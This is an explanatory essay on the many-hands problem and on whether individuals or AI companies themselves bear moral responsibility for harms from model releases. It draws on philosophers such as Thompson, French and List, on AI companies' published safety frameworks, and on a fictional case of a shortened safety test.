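# Many hands and collective responsibility in AI companies

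## The many-hands problem and who decides what in an AI company

The many-hands problem is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. It arises wherever people divide up a task and pass decisions along, as in governments, hospitals, banks and engineering firms. It also arises in companies that build advanced AI, where one group trains a model, another tests it, others design the safeguards, and executives decide whether to release it. If the model then does serious harm, each of them can say that someone else was responsible, and they will often be right.

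Philosophers disagree about who is responsible in such a case. Some hold that only individual people can be. Others hold that the company can be responsible in its own right, as a group agent (an organisation that forms judgements and acts on them in a way that is not just the sum of its members' judgements), and some add that members share in the company's responsibility because of their place in it. A more practical proposal is to give each important decision one named owner, who has the authority to make it and must answer for it afterwards. The choice also matters for safety, because people who expect to answer for a decision may take more care over it, or may only try harder to avoid blame.

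### From public officials to software

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials contribute to a government policy, in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Philosophers at the time were more interested in "dirty hands", the question of whether public office can require acts that would be wrong in private life. Their examples tended to feature a lone official who collected the facts, agonised and acted, which Thompson thought left out a basic feature of modern government. He rejected the two usual solutions to the many-hands problem, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the group as a whole, and argued for tracing what each official personally caused and willed. He returned to the subject in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), which deals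 with complex organisations in general.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996). She feared that nobody would answer for a growing number of harms, and she gave four reasons: the problem of many hands, the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the temptation to blame the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning its products while disclaiming liability for them.

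Nissenbaum and three co-authors later returned to the argument in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which recounts the four levels at which she had found many hands. First, no one person in a software company is responsible for all the development decisions. Second, separate groups of engineers write separate modules, and some modules come from outside the company. Third, the finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. Fourth, where there is a physical machine, the fault may lie in the hardware or in the interface between hardware and code. The most visible cause of an accident is therefore often far removed from the decision that led to it.

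### What blame requires

A fictional case, the release example, illustrates the difficulty. A company is preparing to release a new model. The training lead shortens a safety test to meet a deadline. An evaluator reports a warning sign in the results, with a caveat about how strong the evidence is. A three-person safety committee reads the report and recommends release. The head of product sets the release date, and the chief executive signs off. The model later causes serious harm, and the full test would have revealed the risk.

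Philosophers disagree about what makes someone morally responsible, and the disputes covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* include whether responsibility requires free will. But the accounts used in this field overlap considerably. Thompson has a causal criterion, that the person helped bring about the outcome, and a volitional one, that they did so knowingly and without compulsion. Nissenbaum, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, combined causation with fault. Together, these accounts give four conditions for blame: contribution, knowledge, control and wrongdoing.

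Contribution is harder to show in the release example than it looks, even though seven people had a part in the release. The training lead shortened a test but did not release the model. Each committee member was one of three, and if the other two favoured release, the recommendation might have been the same without her. The head of product chose the date, but a model with the same flaw would probably have done the same harm a month later.

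When people divide work, they also divide information. The training lead, who knows what the test left out, may never see the warning, and the evaluator who saw it cannot know what the missing part of the test would have shown. By the time the papers reach the chief executive, the warning and its caveat may have become a recommendation with a footnote. Ignorance excuses only people who could not reasonably have found out, so the responsibility of those higher up often depends on what they should have asked.

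The people who know most about a model tend not to be the ones who decide whether to release it. An evaluator can write a clearer report but has no authority to hold the model back. The chief executive has that authority, but chooses among options that other people have prepared, after others have already made plans around a release date.

Wrongdoing is perhaps the hardest of the four conditions to establish, because each person may have done roughly what the job required. Teams under pressure shorten tests, careful evaluators add caveats, and a committee that opposed release at every warning would never release anything. The training lead looks like the best candidate for blame, but if the cut was modest and in line with the company's past practice, the harm is grave and the worst individual fault is slight. This doesn't acquit the seven, since a weakened condition may still hold, but it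 explains why some philosophers see a responsibility gap here, meaning a harm for which someone seems to be responsible although no individual is, or not to a fitting degree.

### Answering for the past and looking after the future

Responsibility can be backward-looking or forward-looking. Backward-looking responsibility means being open to blame, or having to answer, for what has happened, while forward-looking responsibility means having a duty to see that something does or does not happen. *The Problem of Many Hands*, an entry in the TAILOR handbook on trustworthy AI, treats both as routes to accountability and links them, since a designer may have to answer for a harmful use of a product because they once had the influence to prevent it.

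However, the person with a duty to prevent future harm is not always the person to blame for past harm. If the company in the release example replaces its training lead after the harm, the successor takes over the duty to make sure the next test runs in full, but the blame for the last one stays with the old lead. The many-hands problem also has a forward-looking version, which arises earlier. Before the release, it may have been nobody's job to make sure the test ran to the end.

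A person can also be accountable for something without being to blame for it. Cooper and colleagues borrow the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what happened, and the forum, which might be a regulator, a court or an oversight committee, can question, judge and sometimes punish the actor. A chief executive may have to appear before such a forum because of her position, even if someone several levels below her was at fault.

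### The chain of decisions behind a model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes AI risk as the product of many separate choices. He mentions the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them, how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back.

Some of these choices come before there is a model to test. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks from November 2026 to improve its safeguards first. OpenAI had made a similar decision in the summer, when it paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Once a company decides to go ahead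 with training, staff select the data and build the training environments, which are the simulated tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards. Mathur also reports that Anthropic assesses significant new algorithms for safety before using them in training.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the development and deployment of a model into three stages. In research, staff train and test the model inside sandboxes, which are closed systems with no live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, customers and the public use it. The model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring at the start, and later more on the model's alignment (its disposition to behave as intended) and on controls built around it. The people who approve a release are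 therefore trusting alignment work that others did months before.

### Who advises and who decides

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which risks to test for, which safeguards to apply and who decides on release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, is built around Risk Reports that the company publishes every three to six months. In-house experts assess the risks and draft the report, which colleagues and usually trusted outsiders then criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with any development or deployment plans that depend on it. They share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, only afterwards.

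Normally two people decide, and the procedure has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The board and the Trust must both approve the report if a marginal risk argument, that a company's models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose, plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Somebody has to judge whether its role is major, and that judgement determines whether the board and the Trust share in the decision or are only told about it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, points out that the reports allow Anthropic to declare the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high and still proceed. Anyone who approved such a report would find it hard to claim later that they hadn't known about the risk.

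Anthropic may release a model between two Risk Reports. It must then publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The Responsible Scaling Officer also has a standing duty to approve relevant development and deployment decisions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on a review before internal deployment. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted reports, so many more people know about the risks than have any power over deployment decisions.

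Outside reviewers can criticise a Risk Report in public but cannot block a release. The Trust can request such a review and must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic's log of changes to the policy dates these powers to April (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic must arrange any review the Trust requests, but may keep the result private. Without a request, a review is compulsory only when a report is heavily redacted and also covers a model that Anthropic has judged to cross its threshold for automated AI research. Whether that second condition is met is now a close judgement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November in which Anthropic states that it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, in the safety documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not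 consider that model to have met the threshold, and that the assessment was uncertain. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true. But unless the Trust requests a review, whether outsiders must see the full report depends on judgements made by people inside the company.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns the advisory role to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group approves the accounts of how a model might cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It then recommends the level and type of safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards against severe harm before release, while one with "Critical"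 capability needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

These rules are changing. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported the planned revision in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework's thresholds, classing Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. The November post on managing risk keeps the advisory group and the board committee, but in looser terms. It says OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, but doesn't specify how many will be.

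At the senior level, the release example fits either company's scheme fairly well. Its safety committee has the same role as OpenAI's advisory group, and the chief executive makes the decision by signing. The frameworks give less help with the training lead, who never made a release decision. At Anthropic, the best chance of catching the shortened test would be the internal review of the draft report, in which colleagues are supposed to look for weak methods and missing evidence, but one of them would have to notice that the test was short and think it worth raising.

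### Learned systems and outside suppliers

Nissenbaum's original argument concerned programs whose rules people wrote. Cooper and colleagues ask what changes when a system learns its behaviour from data. Much of their answer concerns how the work is divided. Some people define the task and gather the data, others choose the type of model, others train it many times and pick the version that scores best on a measure they have chosen, and others monitor the model after release. Developers repeat these steps until the model meets a standard they set themselves. A harm may begin with the definition of the task, or with something as small as a random seed, the arbitrary number that starts a training run. A bias that enters with the data can also grow at later stages, which makes it even harder to tell whose contribution mattered.

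Machine learning also makes wrongdoing harder to identify, because some error is expected. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent. Its developers can describe any single mistake as part of the 6 per cent they expected. If accuracy later falls well below 94 per cent, they may blame a bug when the real cause was negligence. The evaluator in the release example faces a similar difficulty beforehand, since a few bad results in a short test could be a warning or noise.

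Developers also often build on software toolkits and pretrained models from elsewhere. Each of these is itself the work of many hands, so one many-hands problem sits inside another. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use of it, and the user may know little about how it was trained. Cooper and colleagues think part of the blame may belong to the maker if it never specified the intended use. They see tracing blame through these layers as a technical challenge that people can address.

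They had in mind mainly smaller firms that borrow a large company's model. A frontier AI company supplies the model that others build into their products, but it has suppliers too. Anthropic's policy provides for outside parties to run some evaluations, and its recommendations on insider threats cover contractors as well as employees. The company also depends on other firms' software. According to Mathur, it is working to replace that software with its own and is using Claude to speed up the work. That would remove some outside hands, but it would also pass work to a system that, in Nissenbaum's view, cannot bear blame. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The person who chose to rely on Claude's code would still have to answer for that choice.

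Contracts add a further difficulty. If the company in the release example had bought its safety test from a contractor, the contractor would know what the full test could detect, and the training lead would know how much of it the company had skipped. Whether either had to tell the other might depend on the wording of the contract.

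## The view that only individuals are responsible

Individualists hold that only individual people can deserve blame. They think talk of a company's guilt is either shorthand for the guilt of people inside it or a mistake. They reject the kind of responsibility that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) describes, which does not attach to separate individuals or have its source in their free will. The view is attractive because a company acts only through people. If investigators knew what each of the seven people in the release example did, knew and could have done, an individualist would say they had nothing left to learn about who was to blame. On this view, none of the seven could answer a question about their own part by saying that the company did it.

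The philosopher Manuel Velasquez denies that companies can be morally responsible for anything. Thompson is more moderate. He accepts legal and financial sanctions on organisations and objects only to treating them as enough.

### Why not blame the top, or everyone?

When something goes badly wrong, a leader often announces that she takes full responsibility. Thompson (2014) points out in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that, at least in politics, leaders who do this usually suffer few consequences, and that the announcement often cuts short the search for others who were responsible. If the chief executive in the release example accepted all the blame and kept her job, the company might never ask why the test was short. Blaming her solely because of her position can also be unfair, since it ignores what she knew or could have prevented.

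Blaming the whole organisation has a different defect. Thompson argues that if the organisation alone is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. The training lead would be no more to blame than a receptionist who joined the week before. Even when the organisation is blamed, its members bear many of the consequences, and particular officials have to carry out any reforms. Thompson adds that the threat of sanctions is less likely to make people careful if it concerns acts they could not reasonably think of as theirs.

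His alternative is to apply the ordinary tests of causation, knowledge and freedom from compulsion more carefully. Much depends on how investigators describe the outcome. Even if nobody caused "the oil spill", someone may well have caused the failure to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Not knowing that a particular team would skip a particular procedure does not necessarily excuse an executive, because some kinds of fault are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take reasonable precautions.

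Thompson uses the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 to show what is lost when a report leaves individuals out. Its ten members deliberately assigned no individual blame, and one of the co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. The report described failures of management in phrases such as "information was not shared", so anyone who wanted to redesign the jobs concerned could not tell whose jobs they were. Thompson wants names mainly for a practical reason. Even if a faulty structure excuses an official, reformers need to know what that official decided and what realistic alternatives there were. The case shows that a report can describe a failure at length and still leave out information that reformers need, though a single case can't show that naming people leads to better reforms.

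### Can a company intend anything?

*Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (Velasquez 2003) attacks a common argument for treating the company as a separate moral agent. The argument is that companies do things no single member does. Nobody in the release example released the model alone, so the release must have been the act of something other than the employees. Velasquez traces this to the fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that whatever is true of a whole must be true of each of its parts. Four people can surround a car although none of them surrounds it alone, and no fifth thing is needed to do it. In the same way, seven people can release a model together without a separate agent.

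Velasquez also denies that companies literally have intentions. People say that a plant wants more light because this helps predict how it will grow, and he thinks corporate intentions are "as-if" intentions of this kind. A real intention brings about the action of the person who has it, as when a chief executive decides to sign a document and then signs it. A company's plan to release a model has no effect until people form their own intentions, and those intentions then seem to explain everything that follows.

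If this is right, blaming a company as something separate from its members either affects nobody or punishes people who may have done nothing wrong. Holding someone morally responsible for a wrong means saying that they are liable to blame and punishment, but only a company's members can feel a punishment. In the release example, a large fine might cost the evaluator her bonus, even though she reported the warning sign.

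The argument about innocent members is weaker than it first appears. Prison also harms a prisoner's children, but this does not show that the prisoner was innocent or that the court punished the wrong person. A fine could likewise harm the evaluator and still punish the right party, provided that a company can be responsible at all. The view therefore depends mostly on the claim about intentions, which defenders of group agents reject.

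### Asking more of individuals beforehand

An individualist who gives up collective blame needs a replacement for it, especially where each person did roughly what the job required. One option is to expect more care of each person beforehand, so that more conduct counts as wrongdoing. A modest cut to the test is no fault if the training lead only has to follow past practice, but it may be one if people who work on dangerous systems owe more than customary care. Several people may then be responsible for a harm that seemed to be no one's fault.

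In *The future of AI in our hands?*, Persson and Hedlund (2021) ask what responsibility individuals have for steering AI in a good direction. They consider only forward-looking responsibility, not blame for past harm. They doubt that companies can be responsible in any deep sense, since companies are not conscious, but think it useful in practice to treat them as if they were responsible. In theory they are close to the individualists, though they expect companies and governments to carry more of the burden than most individuals.

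Persson and Hedlund borrow five principles for distributing responsibility from the debate over climate change: effectiveness, equality, desert, need and ability. Desert normally assigns responsibility for past harm to whoever caused it. Persson and Hedlund adapt it to the future by asking who is creating the risks and possible benefits of AI, and conclude that people who work on AI have a greater responsibility for its direction than people who don't. The ability principle leads to much the same conclusion, because people with knowledge, money and power can do more.

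Two conditions limit these duties. First, responsibility has to come with influence. Persson and Hedlund imagine an organisation whose annual meeting makes the board responsible for its finances but gives the board no right to decide about its economic activities, which they call immoral and irrational. Second, nobody can have a duty to do what they are unable to do. But ability can change, so where there is good reason for someone to take on more responsibility, that person may have a duty to learn more, and others may have a duty to help. Persson and Hedlund partly accept that anyone who can help to steer AI well should do so, but they would weigh the importance of the task against the burden on the individual. They also worry that giving the most able people the most responsibility would increase their already large influence.

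Elsewhere they apply these ideas to technical experts. They argue that an expert should make a reasonable effort to foresee harmful side effects, even when neither the law nor a manager requires it. Experts who advise decision-makers are responsible for the quality of their advice and for what they recommend, but not for what the decision-makers do with it.

### The release example, person by person

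People who build AI may prefer a more concrete way of thinking about responsibility. Hedlund and Persson interviewed AI experts for *Distribution of responsibility for AI development*, and several of the experts thought about responsibility in terms of the measures it would involve. An individualist can treat the release example the same way, by asking what each person should have known, checked or said.

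The training lead knew that the test had been cut short. The deadline may have justified the cut, but not letting the people who relied on the result assume that the test was complete. The lead should have written down what was missing and made sure that the evaluator and the committee saw it. The evaluator should have checked how much of the test had run. Her caveat about weak evidence may have been accurate and still have misled the committee, because weak evidence is mildly reassuring when the full test has run but is a reason to run the rest when only part of it has.

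Each committee member might plead that the other two would have outvoted her. That may excuse her vote but not her silence, because she didn't need a majority to ask whether the test ran in full. The head of product should have known that a fixed date puts pressure on testing and should have said how far the date could move. The chief executive could not have foreseen this particular cut, but Thompson's standard doesn't require that, because a competent executive should expect common patterns such as teams shortening tests to meet deadlines. She should have asked what the testers had left out, or made it someone's job to find out.

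On this account the release involved several easily explained faults, though they may not add up to the harm. Thompson concedes that after investigators have assigned all the blame they fairly can, the scale of a disaster may still exceed the sum of what individuals did. He proposes appointing particular people to monitor the organisation's structure and to change it, or recommend changes, where necessary. If they neglect this, it will be clear whom to blame next time. He admits the irony that his solution to the problem of many hands requires more hands. A stricter individualist would have to attribute the remaining harm to bad luck, and philosophers disagree about whether that is an adequate answer.

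### Does this ask for too much vigilance?

The question somebody should have asked is easy to identify afterwards, but before the release it was one of hundreds, and a committee member who pursued them all would have been doing six other people's jobs. Companies divide work so that people can rely on each other. A duty to check everything that colleagues do is incompatible with working in an organisation, so the individualist has to say how much checking individual duty does require.

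Part of the answer is to separate reporting a problem from fixing it. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, propose overlapping legal responsibilities for complex technologies, under which someone might have to report a problem without having to solve it. In the release example, the evaluator would have to report what she found, but not repair the test or stop the release. Most roles can accommodate this duty. The three lawyers expect such duties to improve cooperation and safety, but they also warn of a chilling effect on innovation and say that courts may have to work out the details.

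The standard for ignorance also helps, because it requires people to watch only for common failures, not every conceivable one. A shortened test is among the most common failures, and one question would have exposed it. The reply is less convincing when a new kind of system fails in a new way, because there is no familiar pattern to look for. Persson and Hedlund accept that a lone programmer may be unable to foresee the wider effects of a small piece of code, and think it may make more sense to expect this foresight of AI experts as a profession. This is a significant concession, because it moves part of the duty from individuals to a group.

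A duty to signal is also of little use unless someone has a duty to respond. The evaluator reported a warning sign, but the release still went ahead. An individualist therefore needs to demand as much of the people who receive warnings as of those who send them.

### Does the blame fall on junior staff?

Thompson's advice to describe failures narrowly has a drawback, because narrower descriptions are more likely to pick out people who did something definite. The training lead's cut probably left a trace in the company's records, but the chief executive's failure to ask about it left none. Investigators who look for specific acts may find the faults of the people who ran the test but miss those of the people who set the deadline, who had more power to prevent the harm.

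Individualists can reply that their principles imply the opposite. If responsibility requires influence, a training lead who could not move the release date is less responsible than the people who could. The lead still had to disclose the cut, but those with authority over the schedule had a duty to provide enough time for testing. Persson and Hedlund's point about ability also implies that senior staff have obligations. A company that expects an evaluator to speak up must give her access to the full results and a way to reach the people who decide. If she had neither, much of the fault lies with whoever could have provided them.

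This answer is good in theory, but it assumes a fair investigator. A company that investigates itself has reasons to be unfair, since a fault low in the hierarchy is easier to correct and less embarrassing to admit. Thompson wants independent bodies to carry out these investigations and their members to be individually accountable for how they investigate. Without a safeguard of this kind, managers could use the language of personal responsibility to protect themselves, and the training lead would probably be the first person dismissed.

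## The view that the company itself is responsible

On this view, the company in the release example may be gravely at fault even if each of the seven people involved is only modestly at fault. Its defenders don't deny that individuals can also be to blame. But they have to show that a company's wrongdoing can be more than the wrongdoing of its members, and that a company has whatever a person needs to deserve blame.

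### How a flow chart could produce an intention

The philosopher Peter French made the classic case for this view in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He accepted that only something that acts intentionally can be morally responsible, and he found a company's intentions in what he called its internal decision structure. This consists of an organisational chart, which sets out the posts and who reports to whom, and rules for recognising a decision as the company's own. Some rules concern procedure, such as who has to sign, and others are basic policies that a decision has to fit. French argued that when employees follow the procedure and the result carries out company policy, the company has acted for reasons of its own.

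Those reasons can differ from anyone's personal motives. The head of product in the release example may want a promotion, and a tired committee member may want the meeting to end. The company's reason for the release is the one its policies and documents support, perhaps that the model passed its tests and would bring in revenue. If an engineer secretly copied the model and put it online, we could tell from the same structure that the company had not released it.

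French also distinguished companies from crowds. A mob is just the people in it, but a company remains the same company after all its staff have been replaced. Its structure also outlasts them, and can lead well-meaning people to do harm. *Group Responsibility and Historicism* (Collins and de Haan, 2023) cites French's analysis of the 1979 Air New Zealand crash on Mount Erebus in Antarctica, which killed 257 people. Staff had corrected the route in the flight computer the night before, but nobody told the crew.

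The theory's weak point is that a chart describes how a company is supposed to decide. The training lead's cut followed past practice, and probably no written policy allowed it. If only written rules counted, a company could disown almost any failure by writing good rules and ignoring them. French's account works better if settled habits count as policy, but then investigators have to find out how the company actually decides. Velasquez could also still say that a decision reached under the rules is just a set of human intentions.

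### A decision that most of its makers reject

The philosophers Philip Pettit and Christian List, who together developed a theory of group agents, have an argument that doesn't depend on charts. Suppose the safety committee in the release example may recommend release only if the danger is below the company's threshold and the safeguards are sufficient. Member A accepts both claims. B thinks the danger is below the threshold but the safeguards are insufficient. C thinks the safeguards are sufficient but the danger is above the threshold.

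| | Danger below threshold? | Safeguards sufficient? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each member's views are consistent, the majority views are not, because a majority accepts each of the two conditions for release while a majority rejects the release. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma.

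A safety committee can't leave the contradiction unresolved, as a group that met once and then dissolved could, because other people act on its decisions. Suppose it votes on the danger in March, and the testers move on to other work. In April it approves the safeguards, and the engineers stop improving them. If it then votes against release in May, the head of product can fairly ask what is wrong with the model. The minutes would contain no answer, and the engineers wouldn't know what to fix.

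The committee can avoid inconsistency by treating its earlier votes as binding and deriving its answer from them. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, calls this the premise-based procedure. The committee then recommends release, although B and C oppose it. Alternatively, the committee can vote on release directly and then revise an earlier judgement to fit. It might declare the safeguards insufficient, although A and C think they are sufficient. Either way, a consistent committee holds at least one judgement that most of its members reject.

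Changing the voting rules doesn't remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent judgements on linked questions like these while meeting three conditions. The procedure must accept any consistent set of views from each member, treat the members equally, and settle every question by the same rule, based only on their views on that question. The premise-based procedure doesn't meet the last condition, because its answer on release depends on the answers to other questions.

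If three committee members judged the two conditions by tossing coins, 6 of the 64 equally likely combinations, or about 9 per cent, would produce the conflict. The rate in real committees is hard to estimate and could be quite different, because members share evidence and talk to each other. With more conditions, the result can be more extreme. List describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant has broken a contract. They ask whether the defendant did the act, whether the contract prohibited it and whether the contract was valid. Each judge says no to a different question, so all three think the defendant is not liable. But each question gets two yes votes, so the premise-based procedure makes the defendant liable. If the safety committee had a third condition to check, it could likewise recommend a release that all its members opposed.

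An individualist can reply that this involves only three people and a rule for counting their votes. List agrees that a group's actions depend entirely on what its members do, but denies that this makes them the members' actions. A person's actions depend on the visual cortex, the cerebellum and the muscles, yet it is the person who acts. The comparison is imperfect because B, unlike a cerebellum, could have refused to go along with the procedure. She may therefore share some of the blame, depending on what membership involves. But she never shared the committee's judgement that the model was fit for release.

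### When does a group count as an agent?

A strange voting result doesn't by itself make a committee an agent. For List, an agent is anything that has states representing how things are, states representing how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on its surroundings in pursuit of its goals and in line with its beliefs. Even a thermostat can meet these conditions. A company with test results, targets and staff to pursue them meets them easily, while the pedestrians in a stampede do not.

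Velasquez would call these "as-if" beliefs and goals. List replies that social scientists can't explain what firms do without them. Economists, for example, model a firm as maximising its expected profit given its beliefs about the market. He argues that if a science needs a property in its explanations, that is a reason to think the property is real, though other considerations could still outweigh it. Whether social scientists do need these beliefs and goals is open to dispute, because economists also explain firms through the managers, owners and workers inside them, who pursue their own interests under contracts. In those explanations, treating the firm as a single agent is only a convenience, while List's argument requires it to be indispensable.

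Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, treat a group as an agent if modelling it as one, with a goal that it pursues rationally, successfully predicts its behaviour. The prediction also has to hold when something changes. For example, if someone alters the members' incentives, a simple model with one decision-maker should give the same result as a detailed model of all the members. The definition also applies to machines. Some learning systems consist of an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which predicts how much reward they will bring. The actor maximises the critic's prediction and the critic minimises its own error, so neither part aims at the reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step case, the two together behave as a single agent that aims at the reward.

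They also measured how well different voting rules turn people into a collective agent. Their simulation had five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country voted on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility was

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is her own country's pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* describe her preferences. The researchers reduced *a* for some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated where the votes would settle once every citizen had responded to all the others. They then replaced each country with a single imaginary agent that had a utility of the same form. A neural network learned how changes in the citizens' preferences should alter those of the five agents. Finally, the researchers compared the five-agent model's predictions with a crude forecast that ignored the changes altogether.

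When countries took the median vote, the five-agent model's error was 88.6 per cent lower than the crude forecast's. It was 95.0 per cent lower under the more elaborate Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges citizens for the losses their votes cause others. But when a randomly chosen citizen decided for the whole country, the five-agent model did 9.3 per cent worse than the crude forecast.

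Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept that puts simplicity ahead of realism. Still, it supports a claim that French and List both need, that the way people make decisions together can determine whether they form an agent. If a company's releases depended on which manager was on duty, it would be more like the random citizen than the median vote. It would be easier to treat as one agent if it reliably delayed releases when fines rose, whatever its managers privately wanted.

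These results probably wouldn't persuade Velasquez, because they show only that people can predict what a group does by treating it as an agent. He could accept that and still deny that the group has real intentions.

### Is an AI company fit to be held responsible?

Many animals are agents, but people don't usually hold them morally responsible. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit set out three conditions an agent must meet to be fit to be held responsible. It must face a morally significant choice, in which the options differ in how good or right they are. It must be able to judge the options in those terms, which includes having access to the evidence. And it must have enough control to choose according to its judgement. List's variant makes access to information a separate condition.

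An AI company faces a morally significant choice when it decides whether to release a dangerous model. Its ability to judge that choice depends on how it is organised. A safety framework is the kind of mechanism that List thinks could let an organisation make moral judgements and be guided by them, but a framework that nobody consulted would not be enough.

In the release example, the company had the evidence, but the training lead held one part of it and the evaluator the other. Pettit's condition is about access to the evidence, and the committee could have connected the two parts by asking a single question. The company therefore can't plead ignorance of how serious the warning was just because nobody had put them together.

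The excuse is stronger if the company had no way to bring the facts together. It might then really have been unable to judge the release, and it would escape blame because it was badly designed. To prevent this, List proposes that powerful organisations in high-stakes settings should have to show, before they are licensed to operate, that their procedures make them fit to be held responsible. His example is the operator of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank off the Belgian coast in 1987, killing almost 200 people. He argues that if the operator really did not meet the conditions for responsibility, it should never have been allowed to run a ferry service. He admits that the details of this scheme are complicated.

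Another problem is that employees carry out everything a company does, which may seem to leave the company itself with no control. Pettit compares this with a closed flask that cracks when the water inside boils. One particular molecule breaks the glass, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. In the same way, a company's plans and incentives can make it almost certain that somebody will set a release date, whoever is head of product. The company controls the outcome by arranging for someone to bring it about, and that person still controls her own part.

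OpenAI's pause in training and Anthropic's postponement of its next model suggest that AI companies can hold back when they judge that they should. A company might answer that its rivals would go ahead anyway. That could make holding back costly or pointless, but it doesn't show that it was impossible. The excuse would be better if holding back would have bankrupted the company, but it would also raise the question of how the company came to depend on releasing models quickly.

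### Do founders and owners excuse the company?

Companies don't choose the purpose for which their founders create them, and outsiders can later change how they make decisions. Some philosophers, called historicists, think that a history like this can remove a person's responsibility. Collins and de Haan discuss a well-known thought experiment about Beth, a philosophy professor whose dean has her brainwashed into valuing work above everything else. Historicists say that Beth isn't responsible for what she then does, even if she fully identifies with her new values. If that is right, a company whose values and procedures come from other people might have the same excuse.

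Collins and de Haan test this on four invented organisations. In the one closest to the release example, a company that has long put its workers' safety first goes into involuntary administration. The administrator, who has seen the method work well elsewhere, makes the production committee vote only on premises. Majorities then approve cutting safety engineers' hours, delaying machine maintenance and raising output. Any two of these measures would be tolerable, but the three together endanger the workers, and several die. Each committee member voted for only two, and none supported compromising safety.

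Three leading historicist theories imply that this company is not responsible. Collins and de Haan disagree, because the company could have protected its workers and should have known what the three measures would do together. They therefore propose two narrower principles about when manipulation excuses an agent.

The first principle excuses an agent that did everything one could reasonably expect to avoid manipulation and suffered it anyway. Beth meets this standard, since professors have little reason to expect that their deans will have them brainwashed. Organisations seldom meet it, because they consist of other agents who can interfere with them, which gives them reason to take precautions. The company could have written worker safety into its constitution, where no committee could overrule it. The second principle excuses an agent if the manipulation determined even how it acted. The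 administrator changed how the committee voted, but the company still used its own process to decide what to do. Collins and de Haan think both excuses come in degrees, so heavy interference could reduce a company's responsibility without removing it.

In another of their cases, the founders of a clothing company set it up to treat garment workers fairly. They then sell their shares to the public, and the company, under pressure to maximise profit, ends up using sweatshops. Collins and de Haan hold the company responsible, partly because it had not protected its ethical purpose before the sale. An AI company that raises money from investors could face similar pressure. By their standard, a safety commitment in the company's constitution would be a better precaution than one in a policy that management can rewrite, and a company that relied on the policy would have less of an excuse.

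The founders and investors might be to blame too. Collins and de Haan describe their cases so that the designers couldn't have foreseen the harm, which makes the company's own responsibility easier to see, but real founders may know that a structure will create pressure to compromise safety. Collins and de Haan also assume that organisations can be responsible agents, so their argument does nothing to persuade someone who denies this.

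### Blaming something that cannot feel

People normally direct blame at someone who can feel guilty. Companies can't, which is roughly why Persson and Hedlund hesitate to call them responsible. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela accepts that group agents have no experiences of their own but thinks they can still be morally responsible for what they do intentionally. Pettit's conditions support his view, because they require judgement and control and don't mention feeling.

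However, feeling may be part of how people understand that something is wrong. Some philosophers excuse psychopaths, partly because a person who has never felt sympathy or guilt may not really grasp moral reasons. A company is in a better position than a psychopath, because its members do have these feelings. The evaluator's alarm can become part of the company's reasoning if the company has a procedure for passing on her warning and requires somebody to respond. If the company has taught its staff to keep such worries to themselves, it is more like the psychopath.

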